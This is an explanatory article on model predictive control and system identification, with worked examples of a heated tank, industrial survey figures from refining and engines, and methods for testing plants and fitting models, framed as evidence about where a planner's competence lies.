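# Model predictive control and system identification as evidence about where a planner's competence lies

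## What is model predictive control, and which parts change from one plant to the next?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer uses a mathematical model to predict how a system would respond to different sequences of adjustments, then finds the sequence with the best predicted result. It carries out only the first adjustment, measures what happened and repeats the calculation. Shell Oil and the French firm Adersa developed the method independently in the 1970s for refineries and power plants, and engineers now also use it on vehicles, aircraft and robots.

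System identification is the work of building a controller's model of a plant from measured inputs and outputs. Control engineers have long said that this work is harder than the optimization. If they are right, a controller's good performance on one plant is weak evidence of how well the same optimizer would do on a plant nobody has modeled. This matters for any planner, including artificial ones.

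The plant is the system under control, such as a distillation column, a car or a tank of water with a heater in it. An input is a quantity the controller sets, such as the heater's power. An output is a measured quantity the controller has to steer, such as the water temperature. A disturbance, such as colder water flowing into the tank, also moves the output, but the controller does not set it. A constraint is a limit on an input or an output. The objective, or cost function, is a formula that scores each predicted future, with low scores for good ones. The horizon is how far ahead the controller predicts.

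Industry developed model predictive control to handle constraints, the limits on a plant's inputs and outputs. Control theorists of the 1960s already had an optimal controller for linear systems, the linear quadratic Gaussian controller, but their theory generally left these limits out. Qin and Badgwell (2003) point out in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet. A refinery therefore needs a controller that can keep the unit close to its limits without crossing them. Nikolaou suspects in *Model Predictive Controllers* that the energy crisis of 1973 added to the pressure.

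### One control interval

In a chemical plant, the controller typically runs about once a minute. Each time, it first reads the sensors and checks which inputs and outputs are in service, since a valve may have reached the end of its travel or an operator may have taken it over.

Next the controller estimates the plant's state, the set of numbers, written x, that sums up everything in the plant's past that matters for its future. For a simple tank the temperature is enough, while a car needs at least position and speed. Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so the controller takes its previous prediction and corrects it by a fraction of the gap between the predicted and measured outputs. The Kalman filter is the standard rule for choosing that fraction. Most of the commercial products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed used no state and instead shifted all their predictions by the latest prediction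 error, a correction known as the bias update.

Starting from the estimated state, the controller can then use the model to predict the outputs that would follow from any sequence of future inputs. A numerical routine called the solver finds the sequence whose predicted outcome scores best while satisfying the constraints. Just before this optimization, almost all the industrial products run a smaller one to work out which steady operating point the plant should head for under present conditions.

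The controller sends only the first input of the sequence to the plant, usually as a target for a simpler controller that adjusts the valve second by second. It discards the rest and computes a new sequence from a new measurement at the next interval. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, explain that a controller that carried out all of a twenty-move sequence would be acting on old information for the last nineteen moves. Engineers call a plan that runs without new measurements *open-loop*, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the repeated solving as a way of embedding feedback in open-loop optimization. The method is also called receding horizon control because the horizon moves forward with each interval.

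### Why the problem is a quadratic program

In the commonest version the model is linear:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),  y(k) = Cx(k)

Here k counts the control intervals, u holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, and A, B and C are constant matrices. A describes how the plant would evolve by itself, and B describes how the inputs affect it. Few real plants are linear, but most are nearly linear for small changes around an operating point, and frequent re-measurement compensates for some of the error from treating them as linear.

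A usual objective adds up squared errors over a horizon of N intervals:

J = Σ [ (y(k+j) − r)ᵀ Q (y(k+j) − r) + Δu(k+j−1)ᵀ R Δu(k+j−1) ],  j = 1, …, N

The target is r, and Δu is the change in the inputs from one interval to the next. The matrices Q and R are weights. A large entry in Q makes an error in that output expensive; a large entry in R makes the controller move that input gently. The constraints are upper and lower limits:

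umin ≤ u(k+j) ≤ umax,  ymin ≤ y(k+j) ≤ ymax

often with a further limit on how fast each input may change.

These ingredients fit together because of the linear model. Suppose a tank's temperature follows y(k+1) = 0.8y(k) + 0.5u(k). Applying the rule twice gives y(k+2) = 0.64y(k) + 0.4u(k) + 0.5u(k+1). However many times one applies it, the predicted output remains a weighted sum of the present state and the future inputs, with no squares or products of inputs. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows how to stack such a sequence of inputs into a single long vector. Call it U. All the predicted outputs, stacked in the same way, are then

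Y = Fx(k) + GU

where F and G contain nothing but products of A, B and C. The changes in the inputs are likewise a linear function of U, say DU − d, where d holds the input now in force. Put both into the objective and it becomes

J = ½UᵀHU + fᵀU + a constant,  with H = 2(GᵀQG + DᵀRD)

Q and R now stand for the weights repeated along the horizon. The objective is a quadratic function of U, and the limits on inputs and outputs become linear inequalities in U. A problem that minimizes a quadratic function under linear inequalities is called a quadratic program (QP).

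If every entry on the diagonal of R is positive and the others are zero, the matrix H is positive definite, so the objective curves upward in every direction like a bowl. Because the constraints are linear, the problem is convex. It has one lowest allowed point, and a search can't get stuck at a different local minimum. Engineers at Shell first put their controller into this form in 1983, and Qin and Badgwell call the resulting QP "one of the simplest possible optimization problems that one could pose". Standard commercial code could solve it. In an early application, the controller adjusted the fuel gas pressure at a furnace's three burners to hold the temperature of a stream at three places.

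Linear MPC needs a solver because of its inequality constraints. Without them, the best sequence is a fixed matrix times the predicted error, and an engineer can compute that matrix once, before the controller runs. These constraints rule out such a general formula because different limits bind at different moments.

A controller can always keep its inputs within sensible bounds, but a large disturbance may push an output past its limit whatever inputs the controller chooses. No input sequence then satisfies every constraint, so designers usually make output limits soft. The solver may let an output exceed its limit by an amount s, and the objective includes a penalty on s.

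### A heated tank, worked by hand

Take the tank again, with y as the water's temperature in degrees above its surroundings and u as the heater setting, anywhere from 0 to 5. The model is

y(k+1) = 0.8y(k) + 0.5u(k)

In each interval the water keeps four fifths of its warmth and gains half a degree per unit of heating. The water starts at 0 degrees and the target is 10. The controller predicts one interval ahead and minimizes the squared difference between the next temperature and 10, with no penalty on input changes.

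At the start the objective is (0.5u − 10)², a parabola with its lowest point at u = 20. The heater can only be set from 0 to 5, and the parabola falls over that whole range, so the best allowed setting is 5. In general the lowest point is at u = (10 − 0.8y)/0.5 = 20 − 1.6y. The solution of this one-variable QP is that value, or the nearest limit if the value is out of range.

| Interval | Measured y | Best u without limits | u applied | Next y |
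|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 16 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 10.24 | 5 | 7.38 |
| 4 | 7.38 | 8.19 | 5 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 8.40 | 6.55 | 5 | 9.22 |
| 6 | 9.22 | 5.24 | 5 | 9.88 |
| 7 | 9.88 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The heater runs at full power for seven intervals, eases off in the eighth and settles at 4, the setting that exactly replaces the heat lost at 10 degrees. This sequence follows from the model, the target and the limit rather than being programmed in directly.

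A larger, better insulated tank loses a tenth of its warmth per interval and gains only 0.3 degrees per unit of heating. Moving the controller to this tank changes two numbers, 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.3. The same routine computes u = (10 − 0.9y)/0.3 and applies the same limits. The temperature runs 0, 1.5, 2.85, 4.07, 5.16, 6.14, 7.03, 7.83, 8.54, 9.19, 9.77, 10. It reaches the target in eleven intervals instead of eight because the plant is slower.

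Suppose instead that somebody installs the controller on the larger tank and forgets to change the numbers. The optimization still runs normally and returns the exact minimum of its objective. The water settles at about 10.34 degrees, because at that temperature the old model always predicts 10 for the next interval. The error is harmless in this small case, and a bias update would remove it. But it shows up only when predictions are compared with measurements, not in the solver's work.

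### Why real controllers predict further ahead

One interval was enough for the tank because the heater acts at once and always in the same direction. Most plants are less obliging.

Delay is the simplest problem. If hot water takes three intervals to flow from the heater to the thermometer, nothing the controller does now can change the next reading, and a one-interval objective gives every heater setting the same score. Slow plants cause a milder form of the same problem. Seborg and colleagues work through a plant that behaves like five tanks in a row, each with a time constant of 5 minutes. The controller makes one move to reach the target after a chosen number of 5-minute intervals. By their formula, a one-unit rise takes a move of about 5.4 units if the controller has three intervals and 1.4 units if it has six. With only one interval, the move is about 270 units because so little of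 its effect has come through by then, and no real valve has that range.

Some plants first respond in the wrong direction. In Nikolaou's example, raising the input by one unit and holding it there changes the output by 0 after one interval, by −1 after two and by +1 from the third onward. A controller that predicted only two intervals ahead would predict only the drop, so it would lower the input to raise the output. Nikolaou simulated a controller that predicted three intervals ahead with one free move. The loop was unstable, and heavier penalties on moving the input did not stabilize it. A longer horizon might well have done so. Nikolaou instead stabilized the loop by requiring every plan to end on an input that would hold the output at its target indefinitely, together with a suitable penalty on moves.

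Some constraints also bind only later. Suppose a car is 9 metres from a wall and moving 4 metres per interval, and braking can reduce its speed by 1 metre per interval in each interval. Stopping takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres. A controller that favours speed and predicts only one interval ahead doesn't brake at 9 metres or at 5, because the car won't reach the wall in the next interval. At 1 metre, it is too late to stop. A controller that predicts four intervals ahead detects the collision while the car still has room to brake.

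Engineers knew about this from the start. Rafal and Stevens, who controlled a distillation column with a one-step horizon in 1968, conceded that "step-by-step optimal control need not be overall optimal"; Nikolaou attributes their choice to the computers of the time. The working rule today is to predict far enough ahead to cover the full effect of the last planned move. For a plant that takes an hour to settle and is sampled once a minute, the rules of thumb in Seborg and colleagues suggest planning about 20 moves and predicting 80 minutes ahead. With ten inputs, the solver must find 200 numbers each minute, compared with one for the tank, but the problem is still a convex QP.

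### The parts of a controller

The same loop also controls plants whose physics is unrelated to a tank's. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies it to home heating and cooling, penalizing the squared distance from the target temperature and the squared inputs, subject to equipment limits. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Damping IBR-Induced SSOs* (2026) uses a similar sum of squares to damp oscillations in a power grid. In *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026), the plant is software, and a linear model again yields a QP that existing solvers can handle.

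The division between model and solver is especially clear in *A Data-Driven Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft Based on Model Predictive Control* (2024). One routine re-estimates the model's coefficients at every time step, and a second routine plans with whatever coefficients the first supplies. The objective can be changed just as easily. Seborg and colleagues switch the optimization that picks the steady operating point from maximizing profit to maximizing production, or to staying near given reference values, by changing only the weights.

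The parts come apart more cleanly on paper than in operation, though. Nikolaou retells an example by Zafiriou in which the model matches the plant exactly and the loop is stable, given a long enough horizon. The plant is again one that first responds the wrong way. Add a requirement that the output two intervals ahead stay within 0.3 of zero, and the loop becomes unstable; lengthening the horizon does not cure it. To hold the near-term output inside the limit the controller has to make larger and larger moves against the plant's initial response. Model and solver were both faultless here, and the constraint did the damage. So when a controller fails, one has to look at each part in turn, and also at how it sits with the others:

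| Part | In the tank | On a new plant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The numbers 0.8 and 0.5 | Engineers must obtain a new one |
| Solver | The rule that finds the best allowed heater setting | The same code serves while the problem remains a convex QP of manageable size |
| Feedback | A fresh temperature reading at every interval | The scheme carries over; sensors and estimator settings change |
| Objective | Squared distance from 10 degrees | The form carries over; targets and weights change |
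| Constraints | Heater setting between 0 and 5 | The form carries over; the limits change |

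## How widely has the same kind of optimizer been reused?

In principle, an engineer can reuse a solver on a new plant and replace only the parts that describe the plant. Industry has worked this way for about fifty years, on thousands of plants. However, the solvers have not all been the same, and many of the plants have been similar.

### From a textbook idea to a quadratic program

The idea predates the computers that made it practical. Propoi described a controller with a moving horizon in 1963. In 1967, E. B. Lee and L. Markus described the full loop of measuring, planning and replanning in a textbook on optimal control. Qin and Badgwell, who trace this history, credit industry with applying the idea to operating units.

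Adersa and Shell each had a first application in 1973. Adersa called its program IDCOM, for Identification and Command, and one algorithm did both jobs. The model was a list of coefficients, which give the effect of an input on the output one interval later, two intervals later and so on:

y(k) = h₁u(k−1) + h₂u(k−2) + … + h_N u(k−N)

Each term in the equation is a coefficient times an input. After a plant test, engineers know the inputs and outputs and calculate the coefficients, which is identification. During operation, the coefficients and desired output are known and the program calculates the inputs, which is control. The unknowns enter the equation linearly in both cases, so the same iterative routine could solve for either. At Adersa, at least, if identifying the model was harder than planning the inputs, the calculation was not the reason.

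Adersa's first published account, in 1976, already covered three different plants: a column that separates the products of a catalytic cracking unit, a steam generator in a power station and a PVC factory. The reported gains were $150,000 a year at the column and $220,000 a year in energy at two columns of the PVC factory. The steam generator responded more slowly at low load, which a linear model with fixed coefficients can't represent. Adersa's engineers handled this by varying the control interval with the load.

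Shell's version, dynamic matrix control (DMC), at first ignored limits, so engineers could work out its control rule in advance. For catalytic cracking units, they had the program add an equation that pushed a planned input back when it came close to its limit. The quadratic program (QP) of 1983 replaced such equations with a systematic treatment of limits, and Shell reported good results on problems with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs. Products of the later 1980s added rules for questions that a plain QP leaves open, such as which limits to give up when no plan can satisfy them all.

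An older optimizer, the linear quadratic Gaussian controller of the 1960s, had perhaps thousands of applications by 2001, according to an estimate that Qin and Badgwell quote, but it had little effect on the process industries. It caught on sooner in fields such as aerospace, where engineers could afford to derive accurate models from physics. Process units differ so much from one another that such models were hard to justify economically. The cost of good models therefore seems to have influenced where the controller spread. But the theory also left out constraints, and Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture may have mattered most, since plant engineers either had not come across the theory or thought it impractical.

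### What the vendors counted

The best count of industrial MPC is now more than 25 years old. Qin and Badgwell began collecting it from vendors in mid-1999:

| Area | Linear MPC | Nonlinear MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 | 13 |
| Petrochemicals | 550 | – |
| Chemicals | 144 | 22 |
| Pulp and paper | 68 | 1 |
| Food processing | 51 | 9 |
| Furnaces | 45 | – |
| Mining and metallurgy | 37 | – |
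| Polymers | 17 | 21 |
| Utilities | 14 | 7 |
| Aerospace and defence | 13 | – |
| Air and gas | 10 | 18 |
| Automotive | 7 | – |
| Unclassified | 1,601 | 2 |
| Total | 4,542 | 93 |

*Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) reports 2,200 applications in late 1995, and the total had roughly doubled by 1999. Of the linear applications that the vendors classified, 67% were in refining and 91% were in refining, petrochemicals or chemicals. Cars, aircraft and weapons account for 20 entries. So the software had run on thousands of units, mostly in a few related industries.

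The largest single controller had 603 outputs and 283 inputs and ran an olefins plant, which makes raw materials for plastics. If it planned only ten moves for each input, the optimization would have had 2,830 unknowns. AspenTech, the vendor, preferred to put a whole plant under one controller where it could, while other vendors divided a plant into sections.

These numbers are rough because each vendor decided for itself what counted as an application. One entry might be a controller for an entire chemical plant, and another an engine controller sold in several thousand copies. The survey also left out in-house work, both by companies that licensed a vendor's software, such as ExxonMobil and DuPont, and by companies that wrote their own, such as Eastman Chemical, so the true total was certainly higher by an unknown amount.

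Qin and Badgwell's survey is limited evidence of how easily MPC moves from plant to plant, because they approached only vendors with documented successes. They don't report how many projects engineers abandoned, how many controllers operators switched off, or how many units could have used MPC but didn't. Plants can instead choose advanced regulatory control, which combines simpler controllers with switching logic and which *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) names as the other main approach in the process industries.

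No comparable count seems to have followed. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) still cites the 2003 paper for the number of applications, but it also reports a newer survey of opinion. In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control asked its 77 members to rate the practical impact of various control methods, and 66 replied. Of these, 62% said MPC had a high current impact, compared with 65% for system identification and 91% for the simple PID controller. MPC ranked first for future impact, at 85%. Respondents with a background in aerospace or cars rated MPC about as highly as those from the process industries did, so its reputation had spread well beyond refineries. Its use probably varied more between industries, since *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* (Badgwell and Qin, 2014) still describes refining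 and chemicals as the fields where the technology has gained the most acceptance.

Samad and colleagues also report that a project to install Honeywell's system for ethylene plants takes 9 to 12 months. The system combines 15 to 30 model predictive controllers, each running every 30 to 60 seconds, with an optimizer that sends them targets every minute. It typically raises production by $1.5 million to $3 million a year. Honeywell has sold such software for decades, so most of the project time presumably goes into fitting it to the plant, although Samad and colleagues don't break that time down.

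### Engines, cars and power converters

A refinery controller has about a minute to solve its problem. Ferreau, Almér and colleagues, in *Embedded Optimization Methods for Industrial Automatic Control*, give the usual interval as 10 to 100 milliseconds in cars and 20 to 1,000 microseconds in power electronics. The shortest is one three-millionth of a minute. The computer is also usually small and cheap, and no operator can veto a bad answer, so the solver must always return a good enough solution within a fixed time or hand over to a backup.

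General Motors and the software firm ODYS developed a controller of this kind for turbocharged petrol engines that were to enter production in 2018. *Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018) describes how it makes the engine deliver a desired torque while using as little fuel as possible. It adjusts the throttle, the camshafts that time the intake and exhaust valves, and the wastegate, a valve that lets exhaust gas bypass the turbocharger. The controller switches between several linear models as speed and load change, because one would not cover the engine's whole range. Engineers identified each model from engine data, and a Kalman filter estimates the state.

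ODYS wrote the core optimization software so that engineers could configure it for different problems. Bemporad and colleagues say the framework allows an "immediate adaptation" of the design to other engine hardware. That may well be true of the software, but the models come from measurements on particular engines, so a substantially different engine would need new ones.

Car makers reuse the model along with the solver, while refineries reuse the solver with a new model. Samad and colleagues point out that engineers tailor a reactor's controller to that one reactor and can adjust it on site, because the reactor's output may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year. A car's controller exists in tens or hundreds of thousands of identical copies, and changing it means a recall. Reusing the model works only if the cars are similar enough for one set of models to fit them all, which is why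 Bemporad and colleagues stress that their controller tolerates variation between parts.

*In-Vehicle Realization of Nonlinear MPC for Gasoline Two-Stage Turbocharging Airpath Control* describes a different solver for a rather similar turbocharged petrol engine. Its model is nonlinear and comes from simplified physics, so the optimization is no longer a single QP. The controller uses real-time iteration, which makes a linear approximation around the latest plan, improves the plan once and moves on to the next measurement before fully converging. It ran in a modified production car, on a dynamometer and on a test track.

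Solvers are also used in automated driving. *Real-time Nonlinear MPC Strategy with Full Vehicle Validation for Autonomous Driving* describes how a nonlinear controller that steered a Ford Focus progressed from simulation through hardware tests to the full vehicle. Schildbach and Pflughaupt (2025) call MPC a standard tool for making automated vehicles follow a planned path, but they report difficulty in getting it into production cars. The most important obstacles they list are the heavy computation and the complexity of the implementation, and the model is not among them. This counts against any general rule that the model is the hard part, and it makes sense for a car, because engineers can largely describe its motion with known mechanics.

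Optimization is difficult in power electronics partly because some decisions are discrete. A converter that steps down a voltage works by opening and closing switches, and each switch must be either open or closed. Some of the input values must therefore be whole numbers, so the problem is no longer a convex quadratic program (QP). Because the controller has only microseconds to act, some designers solve the problem in advance for all the states the converter may reach and store the answers for the controller to look up.

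Researchers have tried the method on many other machines. Ferreau and colleagues list a hovercraft, a crane, a cryogenic cooling system and robot arms. *GPU-Accelerated Direct Transcription-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) cites work on controllers for a rocket booster re-entering the atmosphere, quadrotors and data centre cooling. Together with the recent home heating and power grid controllers, these examples leave little doubt that the general method works on many kinds of system. But much of the list consists of experiments and prototypes, and working in one experiment is a much easier test than running for years in a plant.

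### What "the same optimizer" means

Sometimes the same optimizer code is reused. *Embedded Quadratic Programming Using qpOASES* (Ferreau, 2015) presents a general quadratic programming solver that takes a matrix for the curvature of the objective, a vector for its slope, and the constraints. The solver needs no information about whether these numbers describe an engine or a distillation column. Commercial packages work at a slightly higher level. The ODYS library now accepts linear, nonlinear and neural-network models, as well as custom objectives and constraints, according to the vendor's own description on MathWorks' *ODYS Embedded MPC* page.

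*Teaching Predictive Control Using Specification-based Summative Assessments* (2022) describes switching between applications with such tools as "conceptually as simple" as changing the model, the constraints and the objective. Samad and colleagues note, however, that running an algorithm on a real plant also requires sensors and actuators, industry-specific communication networks and, in some industries, certification, and that the processor may be several generations behind a desktop computer. They attribute the survival of older control methods in commercial aircraft partly to certification.

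Vendors sold different algorithms even for refineries, where the plants are most alike. Qin and Badgwell could write one objective that approximately fitted every product in their survey, but the products minimized it differently, so two controllers with the same model of the same column could easily make different moves. Several used active-set methods, which guess which limits will bind, solve the problem on that assumption, and revise the guess. AspenTech's product and one of Adersa's used faster approximations. Adersa's other linear product first optimized the outputs and then used any remaining freedom to improve the inputs. Honeywell's drew a funnel around the path to the target and did not correct an output while its predicted path stayed inside.

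Across industries the mathematical problem changes as well. Ferreau and colleagues sort the problems by their structure:

| Problem | When it arises | Common approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex QP | Linear model, quadratic objective, linear limits | Active-set and similar methods | Most refinery controllers; engine idle speed |
| Nonlinear program | The model or the limits are nonlinear | Repeated linear approximation | Two-stage turbocharged engine; Ford Focus |
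| Mixed-integer program | Some decisions are on/off or whole numbers | Search over combinations, or stored solutions | Crane; voltage converter |

A solver for a nonlinear problem can stop at a plan that is only locally best, which cannot happen with a convex QP. Moving from the first row to the second can therefore produce worse plans as well as take more computing time.

The problems still have a lot in common. Nearly all have a single objective and treat the predicted future as certain. They also share a chain structure, because the state at each interval depends directly only on the state and input just before it. The solving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of planned moves for a solver that exploits this chain, but it grew with the cube of that number for the active-set methods in the surveyed products. Doubling the number of moves therefore roughly doubles the solving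 time instead of multiplying it by eight. The chain comes from predicting step by step, which is done for every plant, so a better way of using it helps with both engines and refineries.

"The same optimizer" is therefore best understood as a small set of problem formats, each with a family of solvers. This is a weaker claim than saying that one program can be reused with only a new model. It also means that the model and solver are not fully independent. The two groups of engine designers had similar plants, but their choice of a linear or nonlinear model determined what kind of solver they needed.

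### How the form of the model sets a product's scope

Qin and Badgwell write that a product's technical scope is "largely defined by the form of process model" in it. They use "form" to mean the type of equation, not its numbers.

The model in IDCOM is a list of coefficients that give the effect of an input after each interval. For the heated tank, in which the water keeps four fifths of its warmth per interval, one unit of heating adds 0.5 degrees after one interval, 0.4 after two, 0.32 after three and so on. The list can stop after about thirty intervals, when the effect is below a thousandth of a degree. But in a reactor that produces more heat the hotter it gets, any extra warmth might grow by a tenth per interval. The coefficients would then be 0.5, 0.55, 0.605 and keep rising, so no finite list could describe the plant, although the equation y(k+1) = 1.1y(k) + 0.5u(k) describes it with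 two numbers. A product restricted to lists of coefficients is unsuitable for this reactor, however good its solver is. Two of the linear products in the 1999 survey, DMC-plus and HIECON, relied on such lists.

Other products had subtler restrictions. Process Perfecter, a nonlinear product from Pavilion Technologies, let the size, but not the speed, of a plant's response vary with operating conditions, so it could not represent a plant that heats up quickly and cools down slowly.

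The survey's numbers for polymers also fit the remark. Polymer plants account for 17 of the 4,542 linear applications, under half a percent, but 21 of the 93 nonlinear ones, or 23%. Changing the form of the model opened up polymer processing to predictive control, and Badgwell and Qin's 2002 overview gives that industry as an example of an area where linear technology had done poorly (Badgwell and Qin).

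The nonlinear applications were typically much smaller than the linear ones, and Qin and Badgwell think this was probably because they required heavier computation. If so, the solver also limited the scope, because a richer model is useful only if the solver can optimize over it in time. The 20 aerospace, defence and automotive entries suggest the same. All of them came from Adersa, whose simplest algorithm solves one set of linear equations per interval and then reduces any input that exceeds its limit to that limit. This made it fast enough for tracking a missile. Adersa may have entered these markets for other reasons, but a slower solver could not have been used in the fastest of them.

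A product that accepts any linear model can represent any nearly linear plant, but somebody still has to supply the numbers for each plant, and the effort this takes varies greatly. In flight control, as Samad and colleagues note, engineers can start from the equations of motion, whereas in most process plants they have to start from data.

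## How do engineers obtain a model of a plant?

Engineers who start from data follow a fairly fixed procedure. They test the plant briefly, then run a longer test in which they deliberately vary the inputs. Next they choose a type of equation, fit its coefficients to the recorded data and check the result before a controller uses it. Jørgensen and Lee, in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, warn that a wrong decision at any step can jeopardize a whole control project.

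### The pre-test and the plant test

In the pre-test, engineers move each input in turn and watch the outputs. They adjust the instruments and the simpler controllers that work the valves, and they learn how long each output takes to settle. They also get a rough first model from the data. They can then decide how large to make the steps in the main test and how long to hold each one.

Qin and Badgwell describe the main test as it was done around 2000. Engineers stepped each input 8 to 15 times, far enough that the output's response was at least six times as large as the noise. The test could take 5 to 15 days, depending on the number of variables and how slowly the unit settled. It ran 24 hours a day with engineers monitoring the plant. Operators could intervene to avoid a critical situation, but nobody could retune the simpler controllers, because their behaviour is part of what the model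 describes.

Most of the software packages moved one input at a time. Jørgensen and Lee think engineers mainly feared the unpredictable effects of moving several together. Moving one at a time is sound for a linear plant, where the effects of separate inputs add up, but it is slow. If a unit has ten inputs, and engineers step each one 12 times and hold each step for two hours, the test lasts 240 hours, or ten days. Twice as many inputs would take twice as long. Zhu (2002), in *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, gives 15 to 20 days for a large unit such as one that distils crude oil. Zhu sells competing software but acknowledges one advantage of the old method, which is that engineers see many responses as they happen and get a feel for the plant.

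Engineers had no tool for determining when they had enough data. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers generally tested longer than necessary, which raised the cost.

### Choosing an equation and fitting it

Engineers next choose the type of equation. A list like Adersa's typically needs 30 to 120 coefficients for each input-output pair, while an equation like the tank's y(k+1) = ay(k) + bu(k) may need only a few.

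Engineers then look for the coefficients that would have predicted the recorded data best. Write θ for all the coefficients together and ŷ(k|θ) for the model's prediction of the output at interval k. The prediction-error method minimizes

V(θ) = (1/N) Σ [ y(k) − ŷ(k|θ) ]²,  k = 1, …, N

where N is the number of samples. Jørgensen and Lee call this method the norm of industrial practice. For the tank, each error is

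y(k+1) − ay(k) − bu(k)

and V is a quadratic function of a and b. Ordinary least squares finds its lowest point directly, so this calculation is as easy as the controller's own quadratic program.

However, the prediction starts from the measured y(k), and the noise in that measurement pulls the estimates away from the true values however much data there is. Engineers can avoid this error by starting each prediction from the model's previous prediction instead. But the coefficients then multiply one another from step to step, V is no longer quadratic, and the search can stop at a poor local minimum. A similar difficulty arises when engineers fit several outputs together. Jørgensen and Lee link this to industry's habit of fitting a separate model for each output, which wastes information because the same disturbances affect many outputs at once. Identification can therefore be difficult because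 of the solver as well as the experiment.

### Bias, variance and the price of accuracy

A fitted model can be wrong in two ways. Bias is the error that remains even with unlimited data, often because the equation is too simple. If engineers fit the one-tank equation to five tanks in a row, no values of a and b will reproduce the slow start of the response. Variance is the error that comes from noise in a particular set of data, so another test on the same plant would give somewhat different coefficients. Adding coefficients reduces bias but increases variance, because each one allows the model to fit more of the noise.

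Ljung, in *Identification, Model Validation and Control*, gives an approximate rule for the variance:

Var Ĝ(ω) ≈ (n/N) · Φv(ω)/Φu(ω)

Here Ĝ(ω) is the model's estimate of how the plant responds to an input that oscillates at frequency ω. The model has n coefficients and the test has N samples. At that frequency, Φv is the noise power and Φu is the input power. If a controller is running during the test, Φu includes only the part of the input that comes from the test signal.

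The typical error is the square root of the variance, so to halve it engineers must make the test four times as long or give the input four times the power, which means doubling the size of its moves. Larger moves save time, but they can spoil the product or push the plant out of the range where a linear model holds. Engineers could also use a third as many coefficients, which would allow a test a third as long for the same variance, but the model might be more biased.

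The test signal's power also has to be at the right frequencies. Engineers use long steps to learn where the output settles and rapid switching to learn how it starts to move. For the random switching signals in Zhu's software, doubling the average time between switches halves the error at low frequencies and doubles it at high ones.

Ljung's rule is an approximation for models with many coefficients. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, in *Experiment design for robust control*, caution that it can mislead for small models. They also recount attempts since the 1970s to calculate the best test signal. Early designs fixed the total input power and minimized some measure of the remaining uncertainty, such as the volume of the region in which the true coefficients probably lie. Gevers and colleagues instead look for the least demanding test that leaves the model accurate enough for the planned controller.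 Ebadat, Annergren and colleagues (2013), in *Application Set Approximation in Optimal Input Design for Model Predictive Control*, pursue a similar aim for MPC and try their method on a simulated distillation problem.

These designs are circular because the best test depends on the plant's true coefficients, which the test is meant to estimate. Designers have to work from a first estimate and may need to repeat the test once they have a better one. Around 2001, Jørgensen and Lee found that industry had rarely, if ever, tried such tailored designs.

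### Checking the model

Engineers next check whether the model is good enough. They usually begin with the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted outputs. If the model has captured the effect of the inputs, the residuals should be uncorrelated with them. A residual that tends to rise an hour after a valve opens means the model has missed part of the valve's effect. Engineers also test the model on data they didn't use to fit it, and compare its coefficients with what they know of the process.

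A model can pass these checks and still fail in use. Ljung's example is a plant with one slow response (time constant 1 second) and one fast response (0.05 seconds). A model with only the slow part fitted the data well and passed validation, but when Ljung designed a fast controller from it, the loop was unstable. The test had supplied little information about the frequencies at which the controller worked, and the checks could not make up for that. Plotting the model's uncertainty at each frequency, as Ljung recommends, would have given a warning.

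### Why records of normal operation can mislead

Feedback can make a plant's ordinary records useless for fitting a model, so engineers cannot always skip the test, even though a running plant produces data every minute.

Suppose the plant follows y(k+1) = ay(k) + bu(k), with y now measured from its target, and the existing controller always applies u = −0.4y. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

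y(k+1) = (a − 0.4b) y(k)

The records depend on a and b only through a − 0.4b. If the output shrinks to 0.7 of its value in each interval, two quite different plants fit equally well:

| Plant | With u = −0.4y | With u = −y | Effect of one extra unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | y(k+1) = 0.7y(k) | y(k+1) = 0.4y(k) | 0.5 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.25 | y(k+1) = 0.7y(k) | y(k+1) = 0.55y(k) | 0.25 |

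Ten years of such records would not distinguish the right model from the wrong one. Random disturbances do not help either, because the controller reacts to all of them by the same rule. The wrong model predicts as well as the right one until the engineers start to rely on it and install the new controller, u = −y, at which point the model's predictions fail.

The remedy is to add a test signal r that does not depend on the output. With u = −0.4y + r, the plant follows

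y(k+1) = 0.7y(k) + br(k)

and b shows up directly. If y is 10 and r is 1, the next output is 7.5 for the first plant and 7.25 for the second. On a noisy plant, engineers have to average over many intervals. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and r switches randomly between +1 and −1. The error in b is then about 0.5/√N, or 0.05 after 100 intervals, which is small enough to tell 0.5 from 0.25. With r at ±2, 25 intervals are enough.

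Engineers do not always need to add a test signal. If the plant has also run with u = −y, the two sets of records give a − 0.4b = 0.7 and a − b = 0.4, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Jørgensen and Lee note that data from a nonlinear or changing controller may be informative without a test signal. Gevers and colleagues add that a fixed linear controller can suffice if it is complex enough, for instance because it also reacts to older outputs.

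Limits on the inputs make MPC nonlinear, so its records may be more useful than those of a simple controller. While the heater in the first section's tank ran at its limit of 5, the temperature went from 0 to 2.5 to 4.5. The first change gives 5b = 2.5, so b is 0.5, and the second gives 2.5a + 2.5 = 4.5, so a is 0.8. *Closed-loop identification for plants under model predictive control* (2018) reports success with pure feedback data from a simulated system and an industrial hydrogen plant, and suggests using the method to monitor the quality of a model already in use.

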